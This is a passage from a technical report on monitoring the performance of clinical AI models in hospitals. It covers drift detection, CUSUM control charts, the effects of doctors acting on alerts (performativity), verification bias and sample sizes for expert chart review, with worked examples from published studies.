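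Subasri and colleagues then looked at two ways to limit the damage. The first was transfer learning, in which developers train a model on data from several hospitals and then adjust it for the hospital that will use it. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But adding more and more community data made the model worse at academic hospitals, and one hospital got its best results when the researchers left out another hospital's data.

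The second was continual learning, which means updating the model as new data arrive. In a simulation on records from March 2019 to August 2020, updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates on a fixed schedule. The best version tested for shift in 1,000 hospital stays at a time, used a p-value threshold of 0.01 and retrained the model on the previous 60 days of data. Retraining on longer periods led to overfitting and made the model forget what it had learned.

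The paper reports that these updates raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not updating the model. That figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the paper gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups in its test data. The gain is probably smaller in practice than in the simulation, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best there. Retraining the model also required labels, although detecting the shift did not.

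### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

Noori and colleagues also describe a monitor in live use at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will be admitted to hospital within a year. Nurses follow up with each patient every six months to two years, depending on the risk. In mid-2023 the monitor detected a shift in one input, the patient's latest value for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme in the blood. Clalit investigated and found that its laboratories had switched to a new LDH testing kit in March.

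The shift was gradual, presumably because the model kept using a patient's old value until the next test. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data every three months until September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk would have been off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 point for about 1%.

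The monitor traced a real fault within months, but the fault was minor, and errors this small would rarely change how soon a nurse contacts a patient. The simulation measured only how far the predictions moved and did not compare them with actual admissions. Noori and colleagues point out that the same kind of change in a more important input could have done more damage. Clalit could have avoided the delay if the people who ordered the kit had told the team running the model about it.

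### Disagreement between models

Monitoring software can also check individual cases by running other models on them. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford to monitor AI tools that detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The team tested it on 2,919 scans. For each scan, the system runs five models with different designs, all trained to find bleeds, and reports what percentage of them agree with the main detector. A radiologist can look more closely at the scan when agreement is low. The system needs only the detector's output, so it also works with commercial products whose internal workings are secret.

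Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, report that when the detector found a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy at every prevalence they studied. When it found no bleed, the warnings helped slightly if bleeds were common, but false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

Suppose, for example, that the detector clears 900 scans and 5 of them contain a bleed. If the submodels flag 60% of the missed bleeds and 5% of the correctly cleared scans, radiologists recheck 48 scans to find 3 bleeds. If 30 of the 900 scans contain a bleed, radiologists recheck 62 scans at the same rates and find 18 bleeds.

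Most of the system's own errors involved very subtle bleeds or features that looked like bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult. It also performed unevenly across sexes, ages and racial groups. Each new use requires labelled scans to train the submodels, although using more than about a quarter of the training data brought little further improvement.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the system can also show when a detector is getting worse. This is plausible, since a hospital could track how often the submodels disagree with the detector. But they report results on the reliability of individual predictions, not on whether a detector has declined over time. If a new scanner causes the same errors in the main detector and all five submodels, agreement will stay high while accuracy falls.

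### False alarms from hundreds of inputs

If a monitor tests each of a model's 200 inputs every day at a 5% significance level, about 10 will raise an alarm on an average day even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, which still allows up to 18 days with false alarms a year on average. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect, so each test needs about 2.6 times as many patients to have the same chance of catching a given shift.

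A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. At a rate of 10%, staff can expect about one alarm in ten to be false. Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of this approach that remain valid when a hospital tests repeatedly as new data arrive.

Neither correction removes alarms about changes that are real but harmless. Hospital data vary with the season and time of day. In a Vietnamese intensive care unit, Noori and colleagues found that 39.8% of a tetanus model's nighttime alerts had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% of its daytime alerts. A monitor that compared each night's alerts with the previous day's would report a shift every evening. It should instead compare each night with earlier nights and each winter with earlier winters.

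Hospitals can also run fewer tests by focusing on the model's outputs or on the inputs that most influence its predictions. In the chest X-ray experiments, testing the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as testing the images and outputs together. However, output tests can miss two simultaneous faults if one raises some patients' scores and the other lowers other patients' scores, because the overall distribution may still look normal.

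### What these monitors catch and what they miss

The table applies this evidence to the common causes of drift in models that use structured records or images. Models that use free text need other methods, which a later section describes.

| What changes | Can a monitor catch it without outcomes? |
|---|---|
| A data feed breaks | Usually within a day, from missing or implausible values. |
| The hospital buys a new scanner or laboratory test | Often, if it changes the images or values noticeably. It can take months if old values stay in use. |
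| Different patients arrive | Only if the data reflect what is different about them, and enough of them arrive. |
| Better treatment makes the outcome rarer | Not reliably, unless the treatment is an input. |
| The hospital codes the outcome differently | No, unless the model also uses those codes as inputs. |
| Staff rely too much on the model | Not reliably, because the inputs and outputs may not change. |

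The situation in the third row can hide serious problems. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its developers might test it on a wide range of patients and cameras, while hospitals use it mainly where image quality is poor. If nobody records the type of camera or the patients' ethnicity, hospitals may not notice that they are using the system mostly on a group for which it works badly.

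Label-free monitoring is therefore most useful for catching technical faults and for deciding when to collect labels early. After an alarm, staff can look for a broken feed or a new device, then have experts label a few dozen recent cases to check whether performance has fallen. But a hospital should keep its regular checks against outcomes on schedule even when the monitor raises no alarm, because better treatment and overreliance on the model can both make care worse without setting one off.

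## Automated monitoring against patient outcomes

Once patient outcomes are recorded, a hospital can count a model's errors directly. It then has to work out whether a week with more errors reflects chance or a real decline in performance. The recorded outcomes may also misrepresent the model's accuracy, because doctors who act on an alert may prevent the outcome the model predicted.

### Control charts

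The screening model in the earlier example screens 8 patients with the condition a day, or 56 a week, and misses 20% of them, an average of about 11 a week with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the hospital tests every Monday, at the 5% level, whether the previous week's misses exceeded that average. Even if the model never changes, the hospital can expect two or three false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 93%. Testing all the cases collected so far each week doesn't solve the problem, because each new test is another chance for a false alarm.

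Engineers developed control charts for factories, where the same problem arises. A chart plots a statistic over time with control limits that mark its normal range. Feng, Phillips and colleagues explain that a chart should raise an alarm for special-cause variation, which has a specific source such as a changed data feed, but not for common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process.

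The simplest chart sets its limits three standard deviations from the average, which here means an alarm at 21 or more misses in a week, so false alarms are rare. If the miss rate doubles to 40%, the weekly average rises to 22, and the chart will usually raise an alarm within a week or two. But each week is checked against the limit separately. If the miss rate rises to 25%, the average is 14 misses a week, and the chart could go months without an alarm even though most weeks are worse than the old average.

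### A cumulative sum of missed cases

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence from one patient to the next. Hospitals already use it for people: *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes it as a common way to monitor surgeons' results. To watch for a rise in the screening model's miss rate from 20% to 40%, the chart works as follows:

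1. For each patient with the condition, it compares how likely the result is at the two miss rates. A miss is twice as likely at 40% as at 20% (0.4/0.2). A hit is only three-quarters as likely (0.6/0.8).
2. It takes logarithms, so that the evidence adds up. A miss adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.693 to the sum, and a hit subtracts 0.288.
3. It never lets the sum fall below zero. Otherwise a long good run would build up a credit, and later misses would have to use it up before they counted.
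4. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit, h.

In symbols, S(new) = max(0, S(old) + w), where w is 0.693 for a miss and −0.288 for a hit. With a limit of 4, six misses in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. At the normal miss rate of 20%, the sum loses an average of 0.0915 per patient, so it keeps returning to zero. At a miss rate of 40%, it gains an average of 0.1046 per patient.

A standard approximation turns these averages into a detection delay and a false-alarm interval, both counted in patients with the condition:

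detection delay ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.1046

false-alarm interval ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0915

With a limit of 4, the delay is about 29 positives, or 4 days at 8 positives a day, and a false alarm occurs about every 68 days. With a limit of 5, the delay is about 38 positives and a false alarm occurs about every 195 days. The delay grows roughly linearly with the limit, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

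The approximation ignores overshoot, the amount by which the sum exceeds the limit when it crosses it. With a limit of 4, a rough correction raises the delay to 33 positives and the false-alarm interval to somewhat more than 100 days. If labels take 30 days to arrive, the alarm sounds about 34 days after the change. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 adds little more than a day of delay and about two more missed patients, which seems acceptable for a false-alarm interval nearly three times as long.

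The same chart detects smaller falls in sensitivity, though less reliably. The table uses the same type of approximation and leaves out the label delay.

| Sensitivity | Average time to an alarm, limit 4 | Average time to an alarm, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 68 days | 195 days |
| 78% | 40 days | 94 days |
| 75% | 20 days | 39 days |
| 60% | 4 days | 5 days |

These times are shorter than those of the one-off test described earlier, which needed 53 days of cases to detect a fall to 75% and 317 days to detect a fall to 78%. But an alarm after 40 days is weak evidence of a fall when the chart raises one every 68 days even without a fall, so confirming a loss of two points still requires the longer one-off test. At a smaller hospital with one positive a day, the fall to 60% takes about a month to detect at a limit of 4.

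An alarm shows only that the rate has probably changed. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* used such a chart to track the share of newborns at a maternity service with low Apgar scores, which measure a baby's condition just after birth. Over the year, 27 babies had low scores, ten more than expected at the usual rate of 0.44%, and the chart signalled the increase. The authors still recommend checking the accuracy of the data before looking for any other explanation.

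### Blood cultures in Amsterdam

Few studies have tested these charts on live clinical models. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, calls for more research and guidance on how to monitor such models. One of the clearest examples is *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023), which followed the blood-culture model from the previous section.

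The model estimates the chance that a blood culture will grow bacteria, so that doctors can avoid ordering cultures for patients at low risk. It ran in the emergency departments of Amsterdam UMC from October 2021 to September 2022 without showing doctors its predictions. It made predictions for 3,035 visits in which doctors drew a culture, and 13.4% of the cultures were positive. Each month the team plotted the AUC, a similar measure that gives more weight to the positive cases, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual result. They also plotted the share of positive cultures and several patient characteristics.

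The AUC averaged 0.78, in line with the original validation, and no performance measure crossed its control limits. The share of patients admitted to hospital crossed its limits, falling over the year as the pandemic eased. Schinkel and colleagues conclude that the model continued to perform well as the population changed and needed no correction.

The evidence for stability is weaker than it appears, because the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Each month had only about 34 positive cultures, so chance alone gives the monthly AUC a standard deviation of about 0.05. Control limits set three standard deviations from the average would be about 0.63 and 0.93. If the model's true AUC had dropped permanently to 0.68, a serious loss, the monthly estimate would have fallen below the lower limit in only about one month in five. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates evidence across months, would have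 worked better with so few cases. The authors note that one year is short and that their record system did not store the model's inputs by default, which limited what they could learn about changes in the patients.

### Mammograms with an artificial change

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested the CUSUM chart on a breast cancer detection model, using mammograms from a public collection at Emory. The chart tracked the test negativity rate, which is the share of scans the model calls negative. When the researchers introduced a sudden change of 1.5 standard deviations in this rate, the chart detected it after an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms. Calculating the rate requires no labels, so this result shows how fast the chart can detect a change in the model's outputs, not how fast it can detect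 missed cancers.

An earlier conference paper by the group, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), gives the details. For a metric x measured once a day, with a normal average μ₀ and standard deviation σ, the chart for a decline is

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + μ₀ − x − kσ)

and it raises an alarm when S exceeds hσ. Subtracting kσ each day keeps small dips from accumulating. A second sum with the signs reversed watches for increases. The table shows results for two of the simulated changes.

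| Change | h | k | Average delay (days) | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A metric falls from 0.86 to 0.83 (0.6σ) | 4 | 0.6 | 27 | 404 |
| | 5 | 0.6 | 37 | 1,251 |
| | 4 | 1 | 184 | 8,197 |
| Specificity rises from 83.7% to 87.6% (about 1.6σ) | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 285 |
| | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 990 |
| | 4 | 1 | 7 | 14,979 |

The first change used random numbers from a normal distribution. When the group repeated it with the AUC of a simulated classifier, the delays were similar but false alarms were up to eight times as frequent. A hospital should therefore check the false-alarm interval on its own past data before relying on the formula. According to the later paper, the chart is more robust to other distributions if it is set to detect small shifts.

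For the second change, the researchers used real mammograms. They drew 100 cancer-free exams a day for 60 days, then applied a noise-reducing filter to the images for another 60 days, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. They tracked specificity, the share of cancer-free exams that the model correctly cleared, because the collection contained too few cancers to track sensitivity. Each run had only 60 days before the change, so the longest intervals between false alarms are extrapolations.

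This limits what the experiment can show about harm. The filter raised specificity, but a model that calls more scans negative may also miss more cancers. Screening finds roughly five cancers per 1,000 exams, so a clinic that screens 100 women a day sees one cancer every two days. A CUSUM chart that needs 29 positives to detect a doubled miss rate would take about two months there, plus the time until missed cancers are discovered.

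The chart also needs an initial period in which the model works normally to establish μ₀ and σ. Prathapan presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates the chart's settings and expected detection delay from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept.

A change in the mix of patients can trigger an alarm on the chart even when the model works as well as before for each kind of patient. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracked sensitivity in the Emory collection and, after 100 batches, added more patients from two groups for whom the model performed poorly, including women aged 80 and over. The chart detected the fall in sensitivity quickly, with few false alarms. Such an alarm is useful because more patients are getting poor results, but the remedy is to improve the model for those groups rather than look for a fault.

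A hospital can tell the two situations apart by adjusting the chart for each patient's expected result. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* does this for the outputs of imaging models. It uses age, sex and similar patient characteristics to estimate how likely each scan is to get a positive output, then accumulates evidence that the odds have doubled or halved. A hospital could adjust a chart of missed cases in the same way if it has enough past misses to estimate which patients are likely to be missed.

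### How a useful alert comes to look like a false alarm

All of these calculations assume that the outcome would have been the same without the model. That is roughly true of a silent model, like the one in Amsterdam, but not once doctors act on its predictions. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. The paper cites research that found TREWS reduced hospital deaths by making doctors more likely to give high-risk patients antibiotics. When a patient avoids septic shock because of an alert, the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

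This effect is called performativity. The table below uses invented numbers. In each situation, a model flags 100 patients, and doctors choose at random which of them to treat.

| Situation | Would fall ill if untreated | Patients treated | Share of cases treatment prevents | Fall ill | Fall ill among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | 40 | 0 | – | 40 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| First months of use | 40 | 50 | Half | 30 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
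| Doctors treat more patients | 40 | 80 | Half | 24 | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Hospital adopts a better drug | 40 | 50 | Four in five | 24 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Model gets worse | 32 | 50 | Half | 24 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The observed positive predictive value falls from 40% to 30% as soon as the model goes live. It can then fall to 24% for any of three reasons, only one of which is a decline in the model. A monitor that tracked this value would raise the same alarm in all three cases. It could also miss a real decline, because a drug shortage would push the observed value back up.

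Measured sensitivity also falls. Suppose a model flags 80 of the 100 patients who would develop a complication, and treatment prevents half of those 80 cases. Of the 60 patients who still develop it, the model flagged 40, so its sensitivity appears to have dropped from 80% to 67%. The CUSUM chart of missed cases would soon raise an alarm because the treatment worked. Models that detect a disease the patient already has, such as a cancer on a scan, mostly avoid this problem because treatment doesn't change the diagnosis. A later section covers the further problems caused by retraining a model on outcomes altered by treatment.

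### Following only untreated patients

The table's last column shows that the share of untreated patients who fall ill stays at 40% unless the model gets worse. Monitoring only untreated patients is therefore the simplest remedy, but whether it works depends on the measure used and on how doctors choose whom to treat.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure to monitor because it can change with doctors' treatment decisions even when the model stays the same. In the first section's table of 1,000 patients, 200 are flagged at a risk of 40% and the other 800 have a risk of 2.5%. If doctors treat half of the flagged patients, the 900 untreated patients include 60 false positives and 20 missed cases, an error rate of 8.9%. If doctors come to trust the model and treat 80% of the flagged patients, the error rate among the untreated drops to 5.2% because fewer uncertain cases remain in the group.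 If that trust later fades, the rate climbs back to 8.9%, which looks like a decline in the model's performance. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation, where a CUSUM chart of the overall error rate produced far too many false alarms after doctors' trust changed, although the model had not.

They recommend conditional measures instead, which compare patients who received the same prediction. Examples are the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and the calibration curve, which gives the observed rate of the outcome at each predicted risk. If doctors treat more or fewer high-risk patients, the number of cases at that risk level changes, but the outcome rate among those cases need not change.

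The paper proves that a hospital can monitor these measures using only untreated patients if either of two assumptions holds. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to which patients would have fallen ill without treatment. The hospital can relax this assumption by also grouping patients by other recorded factors that influence doctors, such as age. But the assumption fails if doctors respond to something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks.

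The alternative, time-constant selection bias, allows for such hidden judgments as long as they have a steady effect. Let Y(0) be the outcome a patient would have without treatment and q a predicted risk. The assumption is that

P(Y(0) = 1 | risk q) − P(Y = 1 | risk q, untreated) = h(q)

where the gap h(q), unrelated to the alarm limit h above, stays the same over time. For example, doctors might leave the healthier-looking patients untreated, so that 30% of them fall ill although the true risk for the whole group is 40%. If the true risk falls to 32% and the rate among the untreated falls to 22%, the chart still measures the drop of 8 points correctly. But if doctors become better at picking out the healthy ones, the rate falls while the model stays the same.

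Feng, Gossmann and colleagues designed a version of the CUSUM chart. For each untreated patient, the chart takes the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the risk expected from earlier data, then weights that difference by the patient's predicted risk and any other chosen factors. It adds up the weighted differences from every starting date and uses the largest total. The software sets the alarm limit by simulating many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed. This requires an initial set of patients from a stable period. In their tests, false alarms exceeded the intended rate when that set was small.

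### How doctors' trust affects the delay

The more often doctors treat the patients a model flags as high-risk, the fewer untreated patients remain to test it on. In the table above, a real decline in the model's performance lowers the rate among untreated flagged patients from 40% to 32%. By the formula used earlier, a test needs about 225 of these patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. To leave that many untreated, the model must flag about 450 patients if doctors treat half of them, and about 4,500 if doctors treat 95%.

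Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated doctors with low, medium and high trust in a model whose errors grew most among patients with the highest predicted risk. Greater trust generally lengthened the delay in detecting the model's decline. Their monitoring chart detected the decline more often than the alternatives at low and medium trust, and about as often as a Bayesian method at high trust. A chart that weighted patients to correct for doctors' treatment choices never detected the decline at high trust, even though the researchers supplied the exact treatment probabilities.

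Doctors' trust in the model made little difference to detection speed in another simulation, where errors also grew among the lowest-risk patients. Doctors rarely treat those patients, so enough untreated patients remained for monitoring to detect the problem. A hospital with a trusted model can therefore expect slow detection mainly when errors are confined to high-risk patients, for whom the alert matters most.

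The researchers also tested what happens when selection bias changes over time, contrary to their assumption. If doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model began to decline, the chart's chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%. They consider this unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the decline began. But doctors who notice a model's mistakes could change their habits within weeks, and the sooner they did so, the longer the simulated delay in detection.

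The paper includes one test on real records, from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the team counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The team fitted the model to data from January 2018 to May 2019, used the next 200 patients as a baseline and simulated monitoring from mid-December 2019. Both the paper's chart and the Bayesian method raised alarms in late 2020. The team suggests several possible causes, including a change in how the department gave the drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic and effects of COVID-19 on patients' health. Since nobody knows when the decline began, the test cannot measure how long detection took. The team had also set the chart to accept a 20% chance of a false alarm.

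### Weighting patients or randomising treatment

To track an overall average such as positive predictive value, a hospital has to correct for who received treatment, usually by inverse propensity weighting. If patients of a certain kind have a 20% chance of remaining untreated, each untreated patient counts as five, representing themselves and four treated patients. This method requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If the chance of remaining untreated is only 2%, each untreated patient counts as fifty, and the average changes sharply with each new case.

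*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways of monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. The hospital can leave this decision to doctors, or it can assign appointments partly at random. The table shows what each approach requires.

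| What the hospital follows | If doctors decide | If the hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity, conditional exchangeability and a preliminary period to learn how doctors choose | Positivity |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | The same, plus baseline values for each subgroup | Positivity and baseline values for each subgroup |
| Whether risk estimates are too extreme in any chosen subgroup | Conditional exchangeability and a tolerance for small errors | Only a tolerance for small errors |

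The researchers simulated 12 kinds of decline and compared these six methods with a naive chart that ignored treatment. The naive chart raised an alarm fastest when the decline affected everyone, but only because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Among the methods that accounted for treatment, checking for overly extreme risk estimates detected declines most often. This check needs no weights, so rare treatment choices don't make it unstable. But its result is harder to explain to clinicians than a predictive value, and it can raise an alarm over a small subgroup for which the model was badly calibrated from the start. The authors consider it a reasonable choice for the readmission model even when doctors choose treatments freely, provided the hospital first recalibrates the model if necessary.

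Randomising follow-up appointments meant that more patients received one. This sped up detection when risks changed among patients with an appointment, but slowed it when risks changed among those without. Randomising is also acceptable only when doctors are unsure which option is better. A hospital could randomise follow-up appointments, but could hardly withhold antibiotics at random from patients it believes have sepsis.

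### Patients who never get the definitive test

Detection models have a related problem called verification bias. A model's output often affects whether a patient gets a definitive test, such as a biopsy. If doctors test only the patients the model flags, every recorded case is one it flagged. Its measured sensitivity then stays at 100% however many cases it misses, and a CUSUM chart of misses stays at zero.

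The Amsterdam blood-culture model would have this problem if doctors used it as intended. A doctor who sees a low predicted risk skips the culture, so an infection the model missed may never get a label. During the silent year, doctors ordered cultures without seeing the predictions, so the team could check the predictions against the results. Schinkel and colleagues planned to continue their control charts during a randomised trial of the model. Doctors in the control group would decide without the model, so they could still order cultures for patients it would have ruled out.

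Outside a trial, a hospital can test a random sample of the patients the model clears. Suppose the screening model flags 30 of its 200 daily patients and clears 170, including an average of 1.6 who have the condition. Testing a tenth of the cleared patients, or 17 a day, would find one missed case about every six days. Reliably detecting a doubling of the miss rate would take about 840 tests, or 50 days. The hospital can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing more patients with scores just below the alert threshold, where misses are usually most common, and weighting the results to account for each patient's chance of selection. If the definitive test is invasive or costly, the hospital may have to rely on an expert's judgment of the existing records.

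## Review of cases by experts

An expert who reads a patient's record can often judge a model's output within days, so a hospital can get labels for patients who never had a definitive test or whose results will take months. Expert review is also the main way to check models that write text, since no later outcome shows that a summary left out an allergy. But it is expensive, and experts can read only a few dozen charts each month, which is too few to learn much about rare errors.

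### Drawing and judging a sample

A sound review has five steps:

1. The hospital draws a random sample of all the model's outputs, including those that raised no alert. It adds a second sample of cases where errors are likelier or more dangerous, such as scores close to the alert threshold or outputs that a clinician disputed.
2. Reviewers see the record as it stood when the model ran, without the model's output, and write down their own answer. If the output is a summary, they read the source notes and list the essential facts before they open it.
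3. Two reviewers judge each case without seeing each other's answers.
4. A third expert settles disagreements.
5. The reviewers score how serious each error is as well as whether there is one.

Hiding the model's output from reviewers matters because people tend to agree with a machine's suggestion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), cites an experiment in which even the most experienced mammogram readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested a wrong category. Reviewers who can see the model's output may therefore overlook its errors, which would make the model look better than it is.

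Mayo Clinic checked an assistant that answers patients' questions about their surgery by having two physicians independently classify each of 1,285 exchanges. A third physician helped settle disagreements when necessary (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*). A hospital with fewer reviewers can have two people judge only part of the sample, which is enough to measure how often they disagree. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, used this approach.

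When rating severity, reviewers should score the likelihood of harm separately from its possible extent. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical-care physicians did this for a language model's advice on breathing support. Of 11 cases with errors, they judged harm highly likely in one but thought two could lead to severe harm or death. They found that 95% of the recommendations followed the guidelines but agreed with only 65%, so an automatic check against guidelines would have missed most of their objections. Brady and colleagues also ask whether staff would notice the error and whether they would correct it. A later section covers the errors that clinicians miss while using a model.

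### Why flagged cases are not enough

Experts cannot measure how many patients with the condition a model misses if they review only the cases it flags, even though most such patients are in that group. The screening model in the earlier example flags about 30 of 200 patients a day, including 6.4 of the 8 with the condition. If its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the flagged group will include only 4.8 patients with the condition. Reviewers would see the same drop if sensitivity stayed at 80% but only 6 patients a day had the condition.

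The patients the model misses are among those it clears, so finding them means reviewing the charts of cleared patients. Detecting a doubling of the miss rate would require reviewing about 840 of these charts, which would take 17 months at 50 charts a month.

### How many charts to review

Suppose experts review 50 random outputs in a month and find no errors. The highest error rate compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the rate p at which 50 clean charts in a row would have a 5% chance:

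(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

This gives p = 5.8%, so the true error rate could still be almost 6%. A year of reviews that find no errors, or 600 charts, lowers the upper limit to 0.5%, but only if the error rate stayed the same all year, and the hospital is trying to find out whether it did.

Detecting a change takes more charts than most review programmes collect in a month. The table uses the same formula as before, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, and assumes that 2% of the model's outputs normally contain errors.

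| Error rate rises from 2% to | Charts needed | Time at 50 charts a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,400 | more than 2 years |
| 4% | about 390 | 8 months |
| 6% | about 120 | 2 to 3 months |
| 10% | about 40 | less than a month |

A monthly review of 50 charts can detect a model that is performing very badly, but it could miss a doubling of a low error rate for most of a year.

Stratified sampling can detect an increase in errors with fewer charts than simple random sampling. Suppose a model produces 4,000 outputs, and the hospital classes 800 of them as high-risk. Errors affect 8% of the high-risk outputs and 0.5% of the other 3,200, or 80 outputs (2%) in all. About four-fifths of a simple random sample would come from the lower-risk group, where errors are rare, and reviewers would need about 390 charts to detect a doubling of the overall error rate to 4%. If they instead read equal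 numbers from each group, they would need about 240 charts if the rate doubles in both groups, or about 320 if the whole increase comes from the lower-risk group.

The hospital must then weight the results. If reviewers read 200 charts from each group, they can expect 16 errors in the high-risk charts and 1 in the others. The raw error rate is 17 out of 400, or 4.25%, more than double the true rate. Each high-risk chart represents 4 outputs and each of the others represents 16, so the weighted estimate is 16 × 4 + 1 × 16 = 80 errors in 4,000 outputs, or 2%.

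Weighting makes the estimate sensitive to single findings in the lower-risk group, where one more error would raise the estimate to 2.4%. The hospital also has to record each chart's chance of selection and include every group, because weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being reviewed. Cases that clinicians dispute help reveal faults, but they can contribute to an estimate of the error rate only if the hospital treats them as a separate group and samples the undisputed cases too.

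### How often experts disagree

When errors are rare, two reviewers can agree on nearly every chart and still disagree about most of the errors. Suppose each marks 8 of 400 charts as wrong, but only 4 of these are the same charts. They agree on 392 charts, or 98%. Two people who each marked 2% of the charts at random would agree on 96.1%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieve:

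κ = (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

How well expert reviewers agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), seven Stanford physicians judged whether hospital discharge summaries contained particular facts, such as a new diagnosis. One physician's answers agreed with the majority of the other six with an average kappa of 0.67. Reviewers agree less about severity. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, two radiologists and a senior trainee rated the likely clinical consequences of 572 wrong answers as low, moderate or high, with a kappa of only 0.18. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*,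 which covers advice on bone stress injuries, also found the lowest agreement on harm. A hospital that acts only on "severe" errors therefore needs written examples of each grade, because otherwise its alarms will depend on who is reviewing that month.

Reviewers' mistakes also make drift harder to detect. Suppose a single reviewer catches 80% of real errors and wrongly marks 1% of correct outputs as errors. A true rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% then appears as a rise from 2.6% to 4.2%, and the number of charts needed to detect it grows from 390 to about 740. If two reviewers and an adjudicator eliminated these mistakes, 390 charts would be enough, which means about 780 readings plus the time to settle disagreements. Double review may therefore take little more work than single review for the same power, and it produces labels that the hospital can trust for individual cases.

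Reviewers can change over time too. A new reviewer with stricter standards can make the model seem to be getting worse. A hospital can check for this by mixing some charts from earlier months into each batch and comparing the new scores with the old ones.

### The time review takes

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians took an average of 10 minutes to score each summary of a patient's records with a nine-item rubric. At that speed, reviewing 50 charts a month takes about 8 hours, or 17 if two reviewers score each chart. Reviewing the 390 charts needed to detect an increase from 2% to 4% takes 65 hours, or 130 with two reviewers.

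Watching a dashboard takes far less time. At Mayo Clinic, four analysts took monthly turns checking the palliative-care model described earlier, and Faust and colleagues report times that add up to about an hour a month when nothing was wrong. The analyst who built the model did not take a turn because their job was to retrain it when necessary.

Expert review can still be worthwhile when labels are slow. In the screening example, sensitivity fell to 60%, and the 30-day wait for labels led to 48 extra missed patients. Experts could remove most of that wait if the recent records already contain enough evidence to diagnose the condition. But the test needs 29 patients with the condition, and only 4% of patients have it, so experts would have to read about 725 randomly chosen charts. At 10 minutes each, that would take roughly 120 hours. This much work makes sense after another monitor has raised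 an alarm, but is hard to justify every week.

### Is a yearly check enough?

Brady and colleagues set a minimum of one re-evaluation a year for every AI model in clinical use, using fresh local cases comparable to the original validation set. Elsewhere in the statement, they ask only for a yearly decision on whether performance needs checking.

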